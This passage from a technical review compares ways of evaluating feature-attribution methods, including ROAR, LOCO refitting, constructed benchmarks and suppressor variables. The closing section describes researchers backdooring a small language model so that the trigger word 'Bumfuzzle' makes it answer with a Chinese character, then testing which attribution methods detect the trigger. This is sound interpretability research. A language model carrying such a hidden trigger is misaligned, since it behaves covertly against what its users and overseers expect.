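where $\eta$ is noise with a mean of zero and each input also has a tiny measurement error of its own. Least squares then learns approximately $(x_1 - x_3)/2$. By itself $x_3$ reveals nothing about $z$, but the model relies on it. If we replace $x_3$ with its mean, the prediction changes from $z$ to $z + \eta/2$, so $x_3$ has a leave-covariate-out contribution of $-\eta/2$. If we refit without $x_3$, the new model uses $x_1 - x_2$, which is again almost exactly $z$, and the contribution of $x_3$ is close to zero.

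ROAR would classify $x_3$ as unimportant. This is correct for the data, since a model can predict $z$ without $x_3$, but $x_3$ is important to the first model.

### Holes that give away the answer

ROAR removes different pixels from each image, and the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class. *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation selects the object's pixels, and ROAR paints over them. The retrained network can then classify the picture from the position of the painted patch, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good explanation gets a bad score.

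They measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, by training a network on masks alone. These masks were black-and-white patterns that showed which pixels an explanation had selected, but not their colours. The network reached almost 80 percent accuracy with masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, compared with 85 percent with the full images.

Let $C$ be the category, $M$ the mask and $X'$ the image after removal. Write $I(A; B)$ for the mutual information between $A$ and $B$, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

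$$I(X'; C) = I(X'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid X').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what ROAR is supposed to measure, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. If every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the information leaked by the mask.

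Rong and colleagues make removed pixels hard to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The ranking of explanation methods then depends much less on how one runs the test. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, researchers could rank eight methods by removing the most important pixels first or the least important first, and the two rankings had a correlation of about zero. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.59. Among four related methods, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients came last in one order and first in the other with the fixed colour, but first in both with the new filling.

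Retraining also no longer made much difference to how the explanation methods ranked. Rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.86 and 0.95 for the two removal orders, compared with 0.14 and 0.05 when removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore drop retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 100 minutes to 42 seconds.

This suggests that, for leave-covariate-out contributions, filling in a plausible value for the removed covariate can achieve much of what refitting does with far less computation. But a pixel that can be predicted well from its neighbours then gets a contribution close to zero, as it would under refitting, even if the network relies on it.

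### Pixels with negative scores

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) attribute ROAR's strange ranking of explanation methods largely to how it handles negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image. These pixels can be highly informative, and the retrained network learns to use them.

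A pixel can even lower the probability of a category whose score it raises. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 2 for "kite" (the bird of prey) and 1 for "eagle", which makes the probability of a kite 0.73. A hooked beak then adds 1 to the kite's score and 1.5 to the eagle's. The scores become 3 and 2.5, and the probability of a kite falls to 0.62. The beak contributes $+1$ to the score for "kite" and $-0.11$ to its probability. The sign of a leave-covariate-out contribution can also depend on the choice of output, so anyone who uses these contributions as a reference has to specify which output they explain.

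The original results partly support this diagnosis. The two methods that did well, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, can't produce negative scores. Hooker and colleagues also found that squaring the scores of the three basic methods improved their results, but only to slightly above random removal, so signs can't account for the two successful methods' whole advantage.

Cai and colleagues propose reversing the test by keeping the highest-scoring pixels, removing the rest and retraining. A good explanation should now keep accuracy high. They also propose a version that retrains only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the images. This version is meant to stay closer to the original model and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores and again retrains only the final layer.

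The table gives the gap in accuracy between the keeping test and the removing test, accumulated over the different percentages of pixels. A random ranking would score about zero. The first three columns are for small datasets, and the last two are for ImageNet networks.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
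| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | not tested | not tested | not tested | 30.1 | 30.1 |

On the small datasets, integrated gradients did worse than random under ROAR and best under the new tests. This is weaker evidence for integrated gradients than it looks. Cai and colleagues expected the method to win on theoretical grounds and count the agreement in favour of their tests, so the same agreement can't also be independent evidence for the method. Their tests also blank out pixels with the reference value that integrated gradients uses. Keeping pixels instead of removing them doesn't stop the leak through the mask either. The leak now raises a method's score instead of lowering it, because high accuracy counts as success, although a network whose earlier layers are frozen is probably less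 able to exploit it.

Integrated gradients did little better than random on Swin-T, a transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest cancellation as one explanation and illustrate it with $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the point $(1, 1)$ and a reference of $(0, 0)$. On the straight path between the two points, $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, so the gradient is zero and both inputs get zero. The Shapley value also gives zero, because whichever input joins first raises the prediction by 1 and the other lowers it again. Any additive method that treats the two inputs alike must give zero, since the prediction is 0 at both points. Leaving out either input changes the prediction from 0 to 1, so each has a leave-covariate-out contribution of $-1$. Leaving out one input at a time therefore finds an effect that the Shapley value misses, the reverse of the example with two reasons for refusing a loan.

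### One new model per input

Leave-covariate-out with refitting avoids two of ROAR's problems. The refitted model never receives the removed input, so it doesn't have to handle unfamiliar values in its place. And because the input is removed from every case, its absence carries no information about any particular case.

Leave-covariate-out contributions require training a new model for every input. ResNet-50 usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so treating each pixel as an input would mean training 50,176 networks. Refitting is therefore practical only for tabular data with a moderate number of inputs, or for groups of inputs.

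Chance also affects the results, as it did when useless inputs got large scores in mlr-org's experiment. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values give slightly different predictions. Suppose that, for one applicant, these predictions vary with a standard deviation of 2 points on a credit score. The difference between one fit with an input and one fit without it then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 2 \approx 2.8$ points, even if the input is useless. Averaging 20 fits of each kind takes 20 times the computation and reduces this to about 0.6 points, but not to zero. Deciding which of the many small differences to treat as zero therefore requires a statistical test.

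A t-test on the increase in loss fails for unimportant inputs, which are the ones that matter here. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) explain why in *Semi-knockoffs*. If an input is unimportant, the models with and without it approach the same predictions as the data grow, so the difference in loss shrinks towards zero in every case. A t-test divides the average difference by its spread, and when both shrink to zero together, the ratio no longer follows the bell curve that the test assumes. One remedy is to fit the two models on separate parts of the data, which restores the spread but makes real effects much harder to detect. Another is to widen the intervals, as Verdinelli and Wasserman do.

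Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a test that requires neither refitting the main model nor splitting the data. For each case, they draw two artificial values of the input, the first based on the other inputs and the second based on the other inputs together with the true outcome. They compare the original model's loss with each value in place. If the input adds no information about the outcome beyond the other inputs, the two values come from the same distribution, and either loss is equally likely to be the larger. If it does add information, knowing the outcome helps to reconstruct the input, and the second loss tends to be smaller. Counting how often each loss is larger then gives a valid test, provided that the predictions used to draw the two values are accurate.

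Such a test pools the evidence from many applicants, so it doesn't show whether an input's contribution to one applicant's score is zero.

### Getting the second model for free

Minipatch ensembles avoid refitting by training thousands of small models at the start, each on a small random subset of the cases and inputs. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the small models' predictions. To leave out input $j$, the average includes only the models trained without it. The method also needs no held-out data, because each case can be predicted with the many small models that were not trained on it. Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, credit Gan and colleagues with the idea of using these ensembles for LOCO importance.

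The arithmetic of averaging makes the resulting contributions small. If a share $p$ of the small models includes input $j$, with average prediction $\bar f_{\text{with}}$, and the rest have average prediction $\bar f_{\text{without}}$, then

$$c_j = p\,\bar f_{\text{with}} + (1 - p)\,\bar f_{\text{without}} - \bar f_{\text{without}} = p\,\big(\bar f_{\text{with}} - \bar f_{\text{without}}\big).$$

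Liu and Zheng simulated 200 cases with 500 correlated inputs and gave each small model about 12 percent of the inputs. An input's contribution is then only about 12 percent of the difference between the two groups of models, so random error can easily hide it. The ensemble still separated real inputs from useless ones better than ordinary LOCO, which could hardly distinguish half of the real inputs from noise.

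It was still hard to choose a cutoff, because the scores can be negative and their scale varies between datasets. Liu and Zheng therefore repeat the procedure, each time giving high-scoring inputs a better chance of entering the small models, up to a limit of 80 percent. After a few rounds, they select the inputs whose chance exceeds half that limit. The result is a short list of inputs, but the scores behind it describe the ensemble and would not explain a model that a lender already uses.

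In-context models offer another shortcut. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on about ten million artificial datasets. It makes a prediction by processing a table of training cases together with the new case, without changing its weights. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, point out that "refitting" without an input then only means deleting a column and running the model again. A table with 32 inputs takes 33 runs. Fixed weights also remove the variation caused by random starting values, although a useless column can still shift a prediction slightly. The 2024 version could handle only about 1,000 training cases, because the computation grows with the square of their number.

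### How much data LOCO needs

LOCO importance uses data inefficiently, even when refitting takes little compute. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2025) compares it with the generalised covariance measure (GCM). To compute the GCM for input $j$, one predicts both $x_j$ and the outcome from the other inputs, multiplies the two prediction errors for each case, and averages the products. If the outcome depends on $x_j$ in a way that the other inputs can't account for, the errors tend to be correlated.

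They judge each measure by its standard deviation relative to its average size. In a linear model, the GCM always does better, however the inputs are correlated. Suppose there are two normally distributed inputs with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and write $s$ for the noise variance divided by the squared coefficient. For the same relative precision, LOCO then needs more cases than the GCM by a factor of

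$$\frac{4s + 2(1 - \rho^2)}{s + 2(1 - \rho^2)}.$$

With uncorrelated inputs and $s = 1$, LOCO needs twice as many cases. With a correlation of 0.9, it needs about 3.2 times as many, and the factor approaches 4 as the noise grows.

The GCM can miss a dependence that LOCO detects. If the outcome is $x^2$ plus noise and $x$ is symmetric around zero, the positive and negative products cancel and the GCM is zero, even though $x$ determines everything predictable about the outcome. For curved relationships in general, Zheng and Raskutti prove an advantage for the GCM only under certain conditions.

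### LOCO in SelectArena

The largest practical test of LOCO so far is *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, October 2026), which compared 15 ways of choosing a limited number of inputs on 71 real datasets. Its version of LOCO fitted LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, once with all inputs and once without each of them. It then kept the inputs whose removal reduced accuracy most. Every method had an hour per run, and five kinds of model then made predictions from the chosen inputs.

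LOCO came 13th, ahead of only random choice and one other method. The table compares it with random choice, the top-ranked method (the importance scores of a random forest) and the F-test, which checks each input's relationship to the outcome separately.

| | Random forest | F-test | LOCO | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1,306 | 1,227 | 1,150 | 1,000 |
| Reduction in error compared with random choice | 26.2% | 22.8% | 13.0% | 0% |
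| Stability | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Share of chosen inputs that were real | 77% | 92% | 73% | 68% |
| Seconds per 1,000 inputs | 45 | 0.8 | 6,305 | 0.006 |

The Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. LOCO's rating means it beat random choice about 70 percent of the time. Stability measures how similar a method's choices are when one resamples the data, with 1 for identical choices and 0 for no more overlap than chance. For the row on real inputs, Schäfer and colleagues added columns of pure noise, half as many as the original inputs. They considered using ROAR for this purpose but preferred added noise because ROAR is sensitive to redundant inputs.

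LOCO ran out of time in 23.5 percent of runs, which explains some of its poor performance. But the software had to fill gaps in LOCO's selection at random in only 7.5 percent of runs, so slowness is probably not the main cause. Other likely causes are noise from refitting and redundancy among the inputs. When two inputs are nearly identical, LOCO can give both almost no importance and so discard both.

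Schäfer and colleagues tested the choice of inputs for a new model. Explaining an existing model's predictions is a different task, so a low rank in their test does not show that leave-covariate-out contributions do it badly. The stability score is a greater concern for using refitted contributions as a reference. If resampling the data changes their order, another method may disagree with them only because of noise. Mean replacement and averaging out don't have this problem when they explain a fixed model, because they don't fit a second one.

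## Benchmarks with built-in answers

The result of a removal test depends on how one removes an input and what one measures afterwards. The main alternative is to build the model or the data in a way that determines the right explanation. Amoukou and Brunel did this with the switching model, and other researchers have designed benchmarks this way.

### Reading contributions off an additive model

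The easiest models to explain are sums of separate terms, because the value of each term is its contribution to the prediction. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, write such a model as

$$F(x) = \sum_k f_k(x_{S_k}),$$

where $S_k$ is the set of inputs that term $k$ uses. For $F = 3x_1 + x_2x_3$ at the point $(2, 4, 5)$, the first term contributes 6 and the second 20.

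Most explanation methods give one number per input, so they have no separate number for a term such as the product $x_2x_3$. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group inputs that share a term, add up the explanation's numbers within each group, and compare the total with the group's true contribution. If the true contribution of $x_2$ and $x_3$ together is 20, an explanation passes whether it gives 12 to $x_2$ and 8 to $x_3$ or 10 to each.

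Of five methods tested on 2,000 randomly generated formulas, SHAP came closest to the true contributions, but all five, including LIME, got worse as the formulas gained inputs and interactions. For models fitted to three real tabular datasets, the average cosine distance between the explained and true contributions was at most 0.003 for SHAP and ranged from 0.062 to 0.949 for LIME. This distance is 0 when the two lists of contributions are proportional.

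SHAP succeeds partly by construction, because exact Shapley values within a group always sum to the group's true contribution, measured from its average, if missing inputs are filled in without regard to the known ones. SHAP's errors therefore probably come from estimation. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test leave-covariate-out contributions. These would also be exact for a sum of single-input terms, but in the example, with independent inputs and means of zero, $x_2$ and $x_3$ would each get 20, and their total of 40 would count as an error.

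### One behaviour per model

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of behaviour. They set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each does one known thing. In one network, a yes/no input changes the weight of another input, as when salary counts for more in one age group. In another, a yes/no input cancels the effect of a second one. For example, a normal temperature is no longer reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.

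For the simplest network, a weighted sum, the built-in answers are leave-covariate-out contributions with zero as the reference value. For the two networks just described, Lee and colleagues instead remove the two inputs one after the other. For the logical rules "and" and "or", they split the credit equally among the inputs responsible. The table shows one case of each kind, with each pair listing the attribution of $x$ and then of $c$.

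| Behaviour | Built-in answer | Leave-covariate-out contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ raises the weight of $x$ from 1 to 3, and $x = 2$ | (6, 0) | (6, 4) | (4, 2) |
| $c$ cancels $x$, which would otherwise add 5 | (5, −5) | (0, −5) | (2.5, −2.5) |
| "$x$ or $c$", both true, with outputs of 1 and −1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The order of removal determines the first two answers. In the first row, Lee and colleagues remove $x$ before $c$, and once $x$ is zero its weight no longer matters, so $c$ gets no credit. In the second row, they reverse the order. Leave-covariate-out contributions differ from the built-in answer in all three rows, although most of the benchmark's answers come from differences between predictions with and without an input.

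The measured errors follow the same pattern. On the network with changing weights, integrated gradients and gradient times input matched the built-in answer exactly, while sampled Shapley values had a mean squared error of 0.073. On the network with cancellation, both gradient methods assigned zero to the two inputs and had an error of 0.175, while sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.055.

KernelSHAP, which also estimates Shapley values, had an error of 0.470 on the second network. Lee and colleagues attribute such results to its use of a linear approximation. But with enough samples, KernelSHAP converges to the Shapley values of any model, so using too few samples is a more likely cause. The benchmark also revealed that a popular software package applied one step of DeepLIFT in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the method's error on another network from 62.9 to zero.

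One built-in answer appears to contradict its purpose. Lee and colleagues include a network for which an input of zero is informative, as a heart rate of zero would be, and they want explanations to give that input a nonzero attribution. But their formula for the built-in answer uses zero as the reference value, so it gives that input an attribution of zero.

### Known data and a trained network

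Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, a benchmark published in May, constructs the data and leaves the model to training. Each of three datasets has 5,000 cases, 20 inputs and three classes. A formula gives every class a score, and the class with the highest score after the addition of some noise becomes the label. The three tasks use these scores:

- **Linear:** three weighted sums of the first five inputs.
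- **Sparse nonlinear:** $\sin x_0 + x_1^2$, $x_2x_3 + x_4$ and $\cos(x_0 + x_1) + x_3^2$.
- **Interaction:** $x_0x_1 + x_2$, $x_3x_4 + x_5$ and $x_0x_3 + x_1x_4$.

All other inputs are pure noise. For the linear task, the true attribution of input $j$ is

$$t_j = \frac{|W_{c,j}\,(x_j - \bar x_j)|}{\sum_l |W_{c,l}\,(x_l - \bar x_l)|},$$

where $W_{c,j}$ is the weight of input $j$ in the score of class $c$. This is the size of the input's leave-covariate-out contribution under mean replacement, as a share of the total. For the other two tasks, Katakam changed each input by 0.0001 in both directions to estimate the gradient of the true score, and then multiplied the gradient by the input. The inputs have means of zero, so the result again equals the leave-covariate-out contribution wherever the score is linear in that input, as it is throughout the interaction task. It differs for a square.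 At $x_1 = 2$, the term $x_1^2$ gives $x_1$ a true attribution of 8 before scaling, but leaving out $x_1$ changes the score by 4.

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies an input's distance from its mean by a filtered gradient. The filter uses the average gradient outer product, $M = \frac1n\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at training case $i$. The filter strengthens directions in which the network's scores often change across the data and removes the weakest directions.

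The table shows each method's average rank correlation with the true attributions, followed by the share of attribution that went to noise inputs.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |
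| Gradient times input | 0.52, 30% | 0.40, 46% | 0.43, 54% |

AGOP-IxG led on both measures in every task, although LIME was slightly better at finding the most important inputs in the linear task. The five methods scored almost the same on two real datasets, where Katakam used ROAR because no true attributions exist.

The interaction task puts Shapley values at a disadvantage. If $x_0 = 1$, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1.5$, the built-in answer for the first score is proportional to 2, 2 and 1.5, while the Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1.5. Exact Shapley values would therefore rank $x_2$ first, which the benchmark would count as a mistake.

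A second problem affects every method in the table. The networks for the two nonlinear tasks classified all their training cases correctly, even though the labels contained random noise. A network can only do that by memorising the label noise, and the noise inputs can help it do so. An attribution that disagrees with the reference may therefore describe the network correctly, as with the Lorenz network. Katakam's filter may bring an explanation closer to the formula behind the data but further from what the network does. Lee and colleagues set their networks' weights by hand to avoid this ambiguity.

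### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, proposed in September to use the model's own predictions as the known answer. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to reconstruct the predictions from it. They turn each explanation into one curve per input, $c_j$, and add up the curves:

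$$g(x) = \bar f + \sum_j c_j(x_j),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. The score is the share of the variance in the model's predictions on new cases that $g$ reproduces.

Two of the four methods Selbæk and Hammer tested already produce curves. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction when every case gets the same value of one input. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up small changes in the prediction, using only cases with nearby values of the input for each change. To get curves from SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer average the attributions of cases with similar values of the input. They can't add up a case's own SHAP values instead, because those always sum to the right total, even if someone swaps them among the inputs.

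The results below are averages over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average. Selbæk and Hammer scrambled explanations by shuffling the values along each curve.

| Method | Intact | Scrambled | With refitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
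| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Every score fell sharply after scrambling, so the test responds to the content of an explanation. Replacing the curves with random noise of the same size had a similar effect. The gap between ALE and PDP was too small to count as a difference. LIME's low score is mostly due to scale, since the score rose by more than 0.2 when each curve could have its own weight.

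SHAP's lead depends on correlated inputs. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent, the PDP curves form the best possible sum of single-input curves. SHAP did slightly worse than PDP on all five of their simulated designs with independent inputs.

The comparison did not include leave-covariate-out contributions, but we can work out their score for independent inputs. For the product $xy$ in the Lorenz example, $x$ had a leave-covariate-out contribution of 40 and a Shapley value of 20. The curve for $x$ at $x = 5$ averages such contributions over all cases with $x = 5$, whatever their $y$. If $x$ and $y$ are independent with means of zero, this average is zero for both methods. Every other interaction averages to zero in the same way. Under averaging out, both methods therefore produce the PDP curves and get the same score, although they give different contributions for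 single predictions.

Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee correct contributions. Carmichael and Scheirer compared the two across seven combinations of data and model and found rank correlations ranging from 0.2 to 1.0.

Selbæk and Hammer then used damaged explanations to test other quality scores. A good score should rate an intact explanation above the same explanation with noise added or its values scrambled. Their own score did so in 97 percent of comparisons, and the best of the established scores did so in 98 percent. A score for sparseness, which rewards explanations that concentrate on a few inputs whether or not they are the right ones, rated the intact version higher only 35 percent of the time.

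### An input that contains only noise

Researchers also disagree about which inputs should get zero. Suppose $A = z + \eta$ and $B = \eta$, where the signal $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise $\eta$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The model $f = A - B$ recovers the signal exactly. $B$ is a suppressor variable, like the pure-noise input $x_3$ in the ROAR example. It has no association with the outcome by itself but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the example of a photograph's background, which can reveal the lighting and so help a model recognise the object in front.

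| Measure | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Leave-covariate-out contribution for $z = 1$, $\eta = 2$, mean replacement | 3 | −2 |
| The same case, refitting | 1 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy lost by refitting without the input | 50 points | 31 points |
| Accuracy gained over guessing, from the input alone | 19 points | 0 |

The two methods of removing $B$ change the prediction in opposite directions. Mean replacement raises it from 1 to 3, so $B$'s contribution is −2. Refitting the model without $B$ lowers it to 0.64, the best prediction from $A = 3$ alone, so $B$'s contribution is 0.36. Under mean replacement, $B$ outranks $A$ in about 40 percent of cases.

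Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, propose that an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, so $B$ should get zero. They derived formulas for popular explanation methods in a more general version of the example and found that most of them credit the suppressor. Removing $B$ from the model raises the squared error by $\alpha^2c^2s^2$, where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in $A$ and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Shuffling the values of $B$ raises the squared error by twice as much.

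The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014, does give $B$ zero. It uses the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$ here.

Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* how a suppressor can mislead a reader. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. At their diabetes prevalence of 15 percent, a reading of 130 implies a 99 percent chance of diabetes after 20 grams of carbohydrate, but less than 0.1 percent after 100 grams. Shapley values therefore show large breakfasts lowering the probability of diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that large breakfasts protect against it.

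Martin and Haufe's remedy treats the other inputs as if an experimenter had set them, which gives breakfast a value of zero but requires knowing what causes what. They reject the simpler remedy of scoring each input alone, because some inputs are informative only in combination. Their example, the product of two coin flips coded as 0 and 1, doesn't quite work because a single 0 makes the product 0, but it does work if the flips are coded as −1 and 1. Wilming and colleagues' definition would then rule out both flips, although together they determine the product.

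The reply to Wilming and colleagues is that the model does use $B$. If the sensor that measures $B$ drifts by 2 units, every prediction shifts by 2, and the system's maintainers need to know that. Sarpong and Commey note that, without strong extra assumptions, no standard attribution method shows which inputs matter more for the underlying phenomenon. On that reading, the −2 for $B$ describes the model, and we can't infer anything about the signal from it.

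An auditor would have the same complaint about a zero if $B$ were an applicant's sex, because the zero would hide that a lender's model uses it. However, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use such an attribute only to remove its influence from other inputs. A nonzero contribution would therefore show that the model uses sex, but not whether it discriminates. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a similar problem with image classifiers. Some networks trained on watermarked pictures performed equally well without the watermarks, yet attributions alone could not distinguish them from networks that relied on the watermarks.

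A reference for explaining models should therefore give $B$ a contribution. Anyone who wants to learn about the outcome needs a separate check for association.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt the Pattern method to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, first uses LIME or something similar to approximate the model near the case by a linear function, $\tilde y = w \cdot x$. It then computes

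$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)}$$

from the training data, with more weight on cases close to the one being explained. Gjølbye and colleagues use $\tilde y$ instead of the true outcome so that the explanation still depends on the model.

In a small simulation with two informative inputs and one suppressor, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave the suppressor substantial attributions, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. Gjølbye and colleagues also give a proof that PatternLocal's attribution to a suppressor is exactly zero, but the proof uses covariances from the whole dataset, and these change when nearby cases are given more weight. For $f = A - B$, suppose the signal and the noise are both normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the weights follow a bell curve of width $h$. The attribution of $B$ is then $-1/(h^2 + 1)$ times that of $A$.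 This ratio is −0.1 for a width of 3 and −0.5 for a width of 1, and it approaches the gradient's ratio of −1 as the width shrinks.

The main test used images of simple block shapes on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise turned background pixels near the shapes into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes could also appear anywhere and at different angles, it still beat the other explanation methods, but edge filters did as well or better. Like the untrained-network controls for gene scores, the edge filters show that a method can match a built-in answer without using the trained network. The filters failed on example brain scans with artificial lesions that had no sharp edges. On those scans, PatternLocal's explanations matched the lesions better than LIME's.

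Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of every method to match the true shapes on a separate set of images. Nobody can do this with real data, where the true answer is unknown, so the methods may do less well in practice.

### From small models to large ones

A built-in answer also depends on a definition of importance. When the product of two inputs adds 40 to a score, Carmichael and Scheirer accept any two contributions that sum to 40, but Katakam's answer gives 40 to each input. For $f = A - B$, an answer read off the equation counts $B$ as important, while one based on association with the outcome does not. A method's score therefore partly measures whether it uses the same definition of importance as the benchmark.

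Even if the definition is accepted, results on small constructed models may not apply to larger ones. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that fails on simple additive models is unlikely to succeed on ordinary networks, which contain more interactions. This presumption is sensible but has exceptions. On Lee and colleagues' hand-built network with cancelling inputs, integrated gradients had about three times the error of sampled Shapley values. On networks trained for the same task, integrated gradients had a slightly lower error, 0.060 compared with 0.068 for sampled Shapley values. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network blocks the gradient completely, whereas training spreads the cancellation over many neurons.

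Success doesn't always carry over either. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions that always responded to the trigger word, but they trained the second more aggressively, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from about 50 percent to 8 percent. The built-in answer gives the trigger word all the credit. Feature ablation, the only method that removes a single word at a time, computes leave-covariate-out contributions with a blank as the reference value.

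| Share of credit given to the trigger word | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Removing one word at a time ranked first on both versions, with a perfect score on the second. But on the version that kept its other abilities, every method gave the trigger word less than a tenth of the credit. Other words in the prompt may also affect how strongly that model prefers the Chinese character. If so, the low scores are accurate and the built-in answer is wrong.
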